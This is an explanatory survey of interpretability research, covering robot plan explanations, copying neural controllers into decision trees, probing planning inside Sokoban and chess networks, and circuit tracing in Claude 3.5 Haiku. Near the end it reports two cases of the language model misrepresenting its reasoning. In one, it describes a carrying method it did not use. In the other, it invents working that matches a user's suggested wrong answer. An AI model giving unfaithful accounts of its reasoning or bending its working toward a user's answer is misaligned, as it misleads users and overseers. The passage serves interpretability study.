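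An intervention test on the Fetch can still mislead. The minimally complete explanation for the tuck was that driving requires a tucked arm. This was true, but deleting that precondition from the robot's model may not remove the tuck from the plan, because driving also requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso at the same cost as crouching. The shortest explanation omitted this second reason. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that erasing words from a text can mislead in the same way.

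The explanation is also only correct if the robot's model is accurate. If engineers improved the Fetch so that it could drive safely with its arm out, but forgot to update the model, the robot would keep tucking its arm and explaining that it had to. This would correctly explain why the planner included the step, even though the robot no longer needed it.

The robot's estimate of the person's model can also be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has this model in the same formal language as its own, although they say that in practice the robot would have to learn it. If the person already knew that driving requires a lowered torso, the one-fact explanation would leave them expecting an extra crouch. The monotonic explanation would cover that case, but it would not correct a mistaken belief that the robot had never considered.

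The method also assumes that the person can work out the optimal plan. The *Explicability?* survey found that almost all related work assumed a perfectly rational observer. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people may not be perfectly rational, but say studies have found the explanations useful in many situations.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead proposes turning the person's questions into extra constraints on the planning problem. If someone asked why the Fetch did not leave out the tuck, the planner would try to solve the problem without it and find that no plan works. This tests the planner directly and needs no estimate of what the person believes, but the person has to think of the right question.

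### Language models and learned controllers

Much recent work is on other ways to obtain the two models. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume an assistive robot knows the user's model, because users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's records of objects and surroundings. The robot might explain, for example, that it has no record of the object the user wants, so the explanation need not be about whether a plan is optimal.

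A conversation can also correct the robot. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), a person can interrupt the robot, or the robot can start a dialogue when the person does something it did not expect. The person's or the robot's model may then change. This could help with the improved Fetch if the person knew about the improvement.

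Language models can write the planning model and leave the search to a conventional planner. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, considers this more promising than letting a language model plan directly, because a conventional planner's output can be verified. One of its main research questions is how to make sure the generated model represents what people want. If the language model misreads a request, the planner's explanation may be faithful to a model of the wrong task.

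*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions the emphasis on optimal plans. Hybrid systems combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a battery draining while a robot drives. Optimal planning for them is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A planner therefore cannot always establish that an explanation is complete in the sense used for the Fetch.

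Some robots have no written planning model because their policy came from training. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how to build a readable surrogate model from examples. The system compares a situation where an action fails with situations where the policy uses it successfully, and looks for a concept in its vocabulary that is missing from the failure but present in every success. It treats this concept as a likely precondition and assigns it more confidence as it checks more examples. If no concept in the vocabulary fits, the system can show the user the situations and ask for one that does. The surrogate may correctly describe when an action works, but the trained policy might still have chosen the action for some other reason.

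## A neural controller copied into a decision tree

Engineers train many controllers by *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The trained network is a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action, but nobody can read it. The surrogate at the end of the last section described only the conditions under which a single action works, but researchers can also copy a whole policy into a readable form. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for copying neural controllers into decision trees.

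A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. A tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart might test whether the pole leans right, then whether it is falling quickly. Each series of tests ends at a *leaf*, which gives the action. The tests and leaves are the tree's *nodes*.

### How VIPER builds the tree

The obvious method is to record the network's choices and fit a tree to them, but a good network rarely gets into difficulty, so the recording contains few examples of how to recover. A tree that makes one small mistake ends up in a situation it has no examples for, and makes a bigger one. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, where they searched for short programs, rather than trees, to drive in a car-racing simulator. Using only the network's own laps, the search found no program that could complete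 a lap on either of two tracks. When they also recorded what the network would do in the situations the programs got into, the search succeeded on both.

VIPER avoids the problem by repeating these steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
2. Feed each recorded state to the network, note the action it would choose, and add the pair to those from earlier rounds.
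3. Weight each state by how costly a wrong action would be there.
4. Fit a new tree to a sample drawn according to the weights.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in testing. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

The first two steps come from an older method called DAgger, and the weights are VIPER's addition. Many networks estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. If *V*(*s*) is the reward to expect when the network chooses the action, the weight is

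*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If the pole is upright and the network estimates a reward of 200 for pushing left and 198 for pushing right, the weight is the difference, 2. If the pole is about to fall and the estimates are 150 and 10, the weight is 140, so this state is 70 times as likely to enter the sample. The tree therefore uses its nodes for states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. To play Pong perfectly, a tree needed 769 nodes when trained with VIPER and 7,967 when trained with DAgger.

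The weights are only as accurate as the network's estimates. Some networks output a probability for each action instead of an expected reward, and VIPER then uses the logarithms of those probabilities. The weight then reflects how much more probability the network assigns to one action than another, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

### Scores and proofs

| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score | What the team verified |
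|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | how far the inputs can change before the action does, at 5 states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

In Atari Pong, the network worked from the screen image, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the game, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They showed, however, that a tree is much easier to check than a network. For the tree, calculating how far the inputs could change before the action changed took under three seconds per state. For a network, a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and had not finished the fifth after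 an hour.

For a stronger proof, the team wrote a simplified Pong with known equations and a wall in place of the opponent. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen. If it always returns there within 40 steps, the player never loses, because the same argument then applies again. The team used a solver, a program that can search every possible start at once, to look for one from which the ball doesn't return in time. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered and could miss. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games despite this flaw. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action when the ball is near the edge, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses.

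The original network did not have this flaw. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether it has others.

The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step task and uses a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. In a version without the sideways movement, the team also wanted to prove that the system settles back to its goal after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network brought the system back, because a perfect score only required the pole not to fall. The team had to copy a controller from classical control theory instead of the network to get a tree that did.

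### Short programs instead of trees

Verma and colleagues looked for policies short enough to print in a few lines. They supplied a template, called a *sketch*, that allowed if-then choices between standard control formulas. Each formula responds to the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing. The search made small changes to a program and tuned its constants to bring its outputs closer to the network's.

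One resulting program for acceleration uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets a target engine-speed reading of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The programs were slower than the network, with laps of 62 seconds against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. But on four tracks that neither had trained on, the network crashed every time and the programs finished every race.

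The programs also steered much more smoothly. On the easier track, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. The program arguably drove better, but anyone who read it to learn how the network steers would have been misled.

### Replacement or surrogate

If engineers run the tree in place of the neural network, the tree chooses the system's actions, so a proof about the tree applies to the system. For example, the repair to the simplified Pong tree changed how the paddle moved by changing one test.

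If the network remains the controller, the tree is a surrogate, and proofs about the tree do not apply to the network. The solver found a flaw in the Pong tree that the network did not have, and the network could also have a flaw that the tree lacks.

Even a high-fidelity surrogate will often disagree with the network somewhere in a long task. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on 99% of steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that it agrees on every step of a 200-step task is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. To raise that chance to 95%, the tree would have to agree on about 99.97% of steps, making roughly one error in every 3,900.

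Errors in practice are unlikely to be independent. In the simplified Pong, the tree had trouble mainly near the edge of the screen. If the tree matched on 99% of steps on average, all the errors could fall in one run out of 20, and the tree would be wrong on a fifth of the steps in that run. The average would be the same if the errors were spread evenly across all 20 runs.

The average also doesn't reflect which steps matter. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial example, essentially a corridor with a prize through a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy walks left and turns in at the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with it on every step but one and wins nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees on almost every step but wins nearly as much as the best policy.

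VIPER's weights suit a tree that will replace the network, but they are less suitable for a surrogate. They let the tree differ from the network wherever the choice of action makes little difference to the reward, and a person may still want to know what the network does there. After the first round, VIPER also collects its training states from the tree's runs, but a surrogate has to be right about the states the network reaches.

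### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models from the start when the stakes are high. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who cannot tell when it is wrong have no reason to trust it.

Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the original model may reach its predictions differently. Rudin imagines a program that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the program doesn't use race. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race, and in Rudin's view they were wrong to conclude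 from it that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, did too.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

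Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and harder computation to build, and that companies may struggle to make money from a rule anyone can copy. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

Cart-pole and Pong fit her argument well, but a robot that has to run is a harder test, because most of her evidence comes from records about people or equipment, where the features are already meaningful.

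### How large and how good

One reply to Rudin is that readable controllers become unreadable when the task is difficult. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this complaint about VIPER. One can always list the tests that led to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree. The half-cheetah tree has nearly 4,900 leaves. If it were balanced, each decision would take only 12 or 13 tests, so a person could follow one action and still have little idea how the robot would behave overall.

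Smaller trees can lose a lot of performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. The tree nearly matched its network on cart-pole (488 against 500) but scored much lower on half-cheetah (5,023 against 8,898) and a two-legged walker (1,815 against 3,917). They think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. In one moon-landing task, the tree scored higher than its network (233 against 149).

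Ringer and Tokic then shrank the trees by deleting the least-visited nodes and rerunning the task, keeping a deletion only if the score held up. This reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without lowering its score. Since the test checks the score and not agreement with the network, pruning can make a tree a better replacement for the network but a worse surrogate. They measured readability by the number of leaves and left tests on people to future work.

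Other researchers compute a good small tree directly instead of copying a network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size, but *SPOT* (2025) still describes scaling up tree policies as a key open challenge. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) gives up a little performance for a smaller tree, and its pruning step alone cut the average size by 16% to 58%, depending on the settings. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four because people find large ones hard to understand. It also uses ChatGPT to explain a program in words, and that explanation may not match what the program does.

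### Controllers written by language models

A language model can also write the controller, with no network to copy. In the personal blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 write game-playing programs, watch them fail and revise them. An early program for Breakout stopped at 387 points because it kept returning the ball along a path that hit no more bricks. The agent added a rule that shifts the paddle when the score has not changed for a while, and after further revisions the program reached the maximum of 864. Across 57 Atari games, the median score was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is human level, using the better of two kinds of input for each game. Two standard neural baselines scored 0.80 and 0.98. These are Weng's own figures, and they leave out the cost of running the coding agent.

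Competing against human programmers is a tougher test. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 12 games from a programming contest at Tsinghua University. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with the Claude Code tool, wrote programs that beat every archived human entry in six of the games. Five of those were among the six games with the shortest rules. Another agent was given three times as many practice matches in four of the harder games, but it did not reach first place in any of them.

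In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote complete Python policies for 16 one-player text games. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 choosing each move itself with extended reasoning in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight, and they cost almost nothing to run. Writing programs for two-player games was much harder. Language models also tend to guess a controller's numerical settings. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) adds a numerical search to tune them, much as Verma and colleagues did.

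Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) call policies written as code inherently interpretable in *Code-Space Response Oracles*. That seems too generous for some of them. Yang and colleagues describe one program with at least 477 lines. Weng's controller for a four-legged robot simulates dozens of slightly different movements at every step and picks the best. Someone could understand every line of it and still have to rerun the simulations to learn why a leg moved. Weng also warns that rules can pile up until even the coding agent cannot maintain them.

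Perception is probably the firmest limit on readable policies. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a 153-line program that plays from screenshots, but it relies on fixed positions and colours specific to the look of one game. Weng cannot imagine plain Python code recognising the objects in ordinary photographs, and suggests leaving perception to small neural networks. Some readable game-playing policies already use a network to locate the objects on the screen. If that network misplaces the ball, the tree will still show accurately how the decision was made, but the decision will be based on the wrong position. Where no readable policy performs well enough to replace the neural controller, researchers have to look for the plan inside the controller itself.

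## A Sokoban-playing network whose plan was found inside it

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers often use the game to test planning, and it is where they have come closest to reading a plan out of a neural controller that does not output one.

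In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by reward alone. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of how the game works, so researchers call it *model-free*. Each level had four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of the levels in a test set.

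The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. The network's internal activity carries over between ticks and between moves, so later moves can build on earlier computation. To test whether this mattered, Guez and colleagues made the network wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, while nothing on the board changed. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with the same kind of memory, but without the grid layout, gained nothing from waiting.

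Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, such as doing better with more time, rather than by what happens inside the network. But a network that relies on a large set of rules of thumb might also do better with more time, because it might need several ticks to choose a move.

### A probe for every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and examined its internals. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

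The design helped, because each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might record two things about the square:

- whether the agent (the player's piece) will step onto it later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will come next time
- whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next box will go

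The possible answers to both questions are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels to the end and then labelled every square at every step. They trained probes to predict the labels from the network's activity. Each probe took as input the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had 32 weights for each of the five answers, 160 in all, so it could do little to work out a route by itself.

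Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes with *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Depending on the layer, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's direction and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes. Probes that saw the board instead of the network's activity scored 0.23 and 0.25.

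That comparison overstates the network's advantage, because a probe that sees one square of the board can detect only what that square holds, such as a wall or a box. With a patch of nine squares, the probes on the board reached 0.46 and 0.52. The probes on the network's activity rose only slightly, to about 0.9 and 0.94, so most of the information about a square must be in the network's activity at that square.

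Bush and colleagues also tested the guess that the network stores its plan as a list of moves (left, left, up, right), which turned out to be wrong. If the plan were a list, a probe should be able to read off the move the network would make in, say, five steps. Probes trained to do this received the whole board's activity and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be more like a map covered in arrows. Where the planned paths cross, the map doesn't show which one the agent will follow first.

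### How the plan changes before a move

With a probe on every square, the researchers could draw the arrows at each tick and watch the plan develop. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the first plan took the shortest route, sending a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later the arrows showed a longer route that kept the corridor open.

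These are chosen examples, and Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative, but they also report two measurements. First, they made the network wait for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During the wait, the decoded plan increasingly matched the moves the network later made. Second, they built levels in which the obvious first push closes off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. A search that works backwards from the far end should take longer when the corridor is longer, and the network did need more time on longer corridors. It solved, without waiting, at least half of the levels with two-square corridors, but it needed three steps of waiting to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors.

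The decoded plans often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, and more of them are in the agent's path than in the boxes' paths. The network usually corrects them in later ticks or moves. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and works out the agent's path afterwards.

### Writing a different plan into the network

As with the hospital cart, finding the arrows does not show that the network uses them. The labels came from the network's own behaviour, so a probe could also draw on by-products that the network never uses again.

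To find out, Bush and colleagues used the probes to change the network's internal state as well as read it. A probe's score for "never" at a square is *w* · *h*, where *h* is the square's 32 numbers and *w* is the probe's weights for that answer. Adding *w* to *h* raises the score by |*w*|², so it should make the network more likely to represent the square as one the agent will never enter.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. In half of the levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other half it had to push a box to a target. At every step, they wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights of similar size.

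| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Box goes the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network abandon it, but their results varied greatly from one set to the next. The trained probes still did much better, and when the researchers decoded the plan again a few moves later, it often showed a new route that included squares they had not altered. That is hard to explain if the arrows are only by-products.

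The walking levels have another possible explanation. The agent never enters a wall, so every wall square has the label "never", and writing "never" on a square might make the network treat it as a wall. The agent would then go the long way without anyone having edited its plan. The success rate did fall when the researchers wrote the arrow without "never", and it fell much further in the walking levels than in the box levels.

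A further experiment used only arrows, on 200 levels with a corridor that the obvious first push would block. Without time to wait, the network solved none of them. The researchers then added an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, an arrow that pushed the box out of the way, or both. With these arrows the network solved levels it had failed, at a rate that depended on the layer and the type of arrow. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because random damage is unlikely to make a network solve a puzzle.

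### Good probes with little effect

Handmade levels are easy to interpret but may not be typical. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels, working at the same time as Bush's group. They also edited the activity more precisely, raising the score for the chosen direction to a fixed value and setting the other scores to zero.

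| What the probe predicts | F1 | Action changed as intended, average | Action changed as intended, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100 here. Edits that would have got a box stuck tended to fail, so the "best case" figure counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious dead end.

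The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but neither gives much control over what the network does. Editing the direction of the boxes works about half the time on average. The F1 scores alone therefore don't show how much of this information the network acts on.

The weak result for the agent's direction seems inconsistent with the success rates above 90% in Bush's walking levels. A later paper from the same group suggests this is because the signals for the agent's movement matter only when it is not pushing a box. In Bush's levels, the agent chose between two routes without pushing a box. In ordinary play it is often pushing one, and then the plan for the box determines the move.

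Taufeeque and colleagues also used the box probe to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles come in the first five steps of a level, and the decoded plan improves faster during them than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, standing still replaced many of the circling steps. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to plan, which would be hard to guess from watching the agent.

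### How the network draws a path

A probe shows where information is, but not how the network produced it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to examine the network's weights. Each layer has 32 *channels*, one for each of the 32 numbers on a square, and the researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. Many can be read without a probe. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers call 59 of the 96 channels *path channels* because together these hold the plan.

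Paths develop in four ways:

- **Starting.** Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
- **Extending.** At each tick, other weights copy the activity in a channel one square further along its direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker ones pass it to a channel for another direction, so paths turn mostly when they can't go straight on.
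- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a path also carry these back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route take over.
- **Choosing.** When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers checked the last of these on a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within a couple of steps one had suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both stayed active.

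Wiping the path channels' memory between moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. The group would have been unlikely to try that change if its account of the weights had been vague or mistaken.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one. This seems too harsh on the box probe. Directly editing the box channels changed the action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits made with the probe, and the probe's figure seems to come from harder levels. The criticism fits the agent probe better, because edits made with it worked only 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the agent channels.

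The weights also show why the network usually takes the shorter of two routes, which the arrows do not. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels don't record length. Paths grow by a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses its rival. The researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer route. The decoded plan had correctly shown where the box would go, but a reader who concluded that the network compares the lengths of routes would have been wrong about the mechanism.

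It is still unclear whether to call this process a search. Bush's group compares it to a standard method that searches from both ends at once. The 2024 paper reserved the word "search" for a process that generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the one with the highest value. It found no sign that the network stores such a value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. The 2025 paper is closer to Bush's view, since it shows rival paths active together and argues that a path's strength works somewhat like a value. It also describes itself as a partial account, and the researchers could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

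### Looking ahead in chess

These networks were all small and trained for research. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that, like AlphaGo, combines search with neural networks. They removed the search and kept the network that proposes moves. It has 109 million weights, compared with 1.29 million in the Sokoban network of Taufeeque's group. Leela's network processes each position in a single pass and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

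The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version does not. In each, they focused on the best line of play: a move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, information about that next move should affect its choice of the first.

They tested this by changing one detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and running the network on both versions. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered version into the original. Most squares made little difference. But in the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the square where the *next* move would land cut the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. On average, the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would have lowered it only to about 37%.

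Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. In over 10% of puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could read the later move with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line.

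Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. Many of the puzzles begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures on the same square, and the effects are weaker in the others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network considers more than one line of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

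A network can also contain a plan and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles that the chess network "forgets", and argues that expectations learned in training can override the look-ahead. An observer might then decode the right continuation from such a network but see it play a different move.

### Why a small grid helps

Bush and colleagues think their method could apply to any model-free agent, and suggest looking for a plan of which bricks to remove in an agent that plays Breakout. But researchers first have to guess what the plan is made of. This was fairly easy in Sokoban, because a move affects only neighbouring squares and the network's activity has the same layout as the board. The chess network also keeps separate activity for each square. Most networks have no such layout, so if a probe fails, there may be no plan, or the researchers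 may have looked for the wrong components or in the wrong place.

Sokoban also makes the answers easy to check. The game has no chance events, researchers can label every square by letting the network finish the level, and they can build new levels to test two explanations against each other. Researchers can't label the steps of a plan to write an essay or fix a program this way. Bush's group reports evidence of planning in another type of network and preliminary probing results from a simplified Pac-Man, but says it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

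Some evidence of planning also comes from language models, including one that planned ahead for a rhyme. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations usually hold only for the prompt that researchers tested, whereas an account of the weights applies to every input. A language model can also describe its own method in words, which researchers can compare with what they find inside it.

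## A language model that adds one way and describes another

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method most people learn at school. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the calculation inside the network and finds that the model used a different method.

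### Circuit tracing

A language model writes one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Components called *attention* move information between positions in the text, and artificial neurons process the information at each position. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so inspecting neurons one by one explains little.

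*Circuit tracing* therefore replaces the neurons with *features*, which are easier to interpret. Features are off most of the time and often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 9". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using features. The training penalises both errors in the output and having many features on at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

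For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution = *a* · *w*

Here *a* is how strongly the earlier feature is on, and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later feature on that prompt. The resulting graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the parts with little influence on the output, typically leaving a tenth of the features, which still explain about 80% of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

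The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction for its errors that makes its output match the original's exactly. It may still work differently inside, so they treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or injecting features in the original model.

For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly answers "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and injected California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the model must have been using the state as an intermediate step.

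### Two routes to 95

For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path gives the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision.

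Ameisen and colleagues checked that the paths were separate by setting features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the estimate did not disrupt the last-digit path. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits.

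The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer 95 in the conversation, in case the model adds differently where somebody may ask it to explain itself. They found the same set of features. The model's explanation was partly right, because the network looks up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table. But it estimates the whole sum to get the tens digit, rather than carrying a 1.

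Comparing the explanation with the answer would not have exposed this, because carrying the 1 also gives 95.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the same study, the researchers looked at how the model writes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

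When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Changing the features at any other position had no effect on the last word.

Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new word didn't rhyme, so the model was following the planted plan instead of the rhyme scheme.

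As with the Sokoban plan, the evidence is strong because editing the plan changed the behaviour in the expected way. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' tools may have missed the features.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In both of these examples, the network computed something that the model did not write down. In another, the model wrote out false working for a problem that required it to multiply cos(23423) by 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

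The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. In the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

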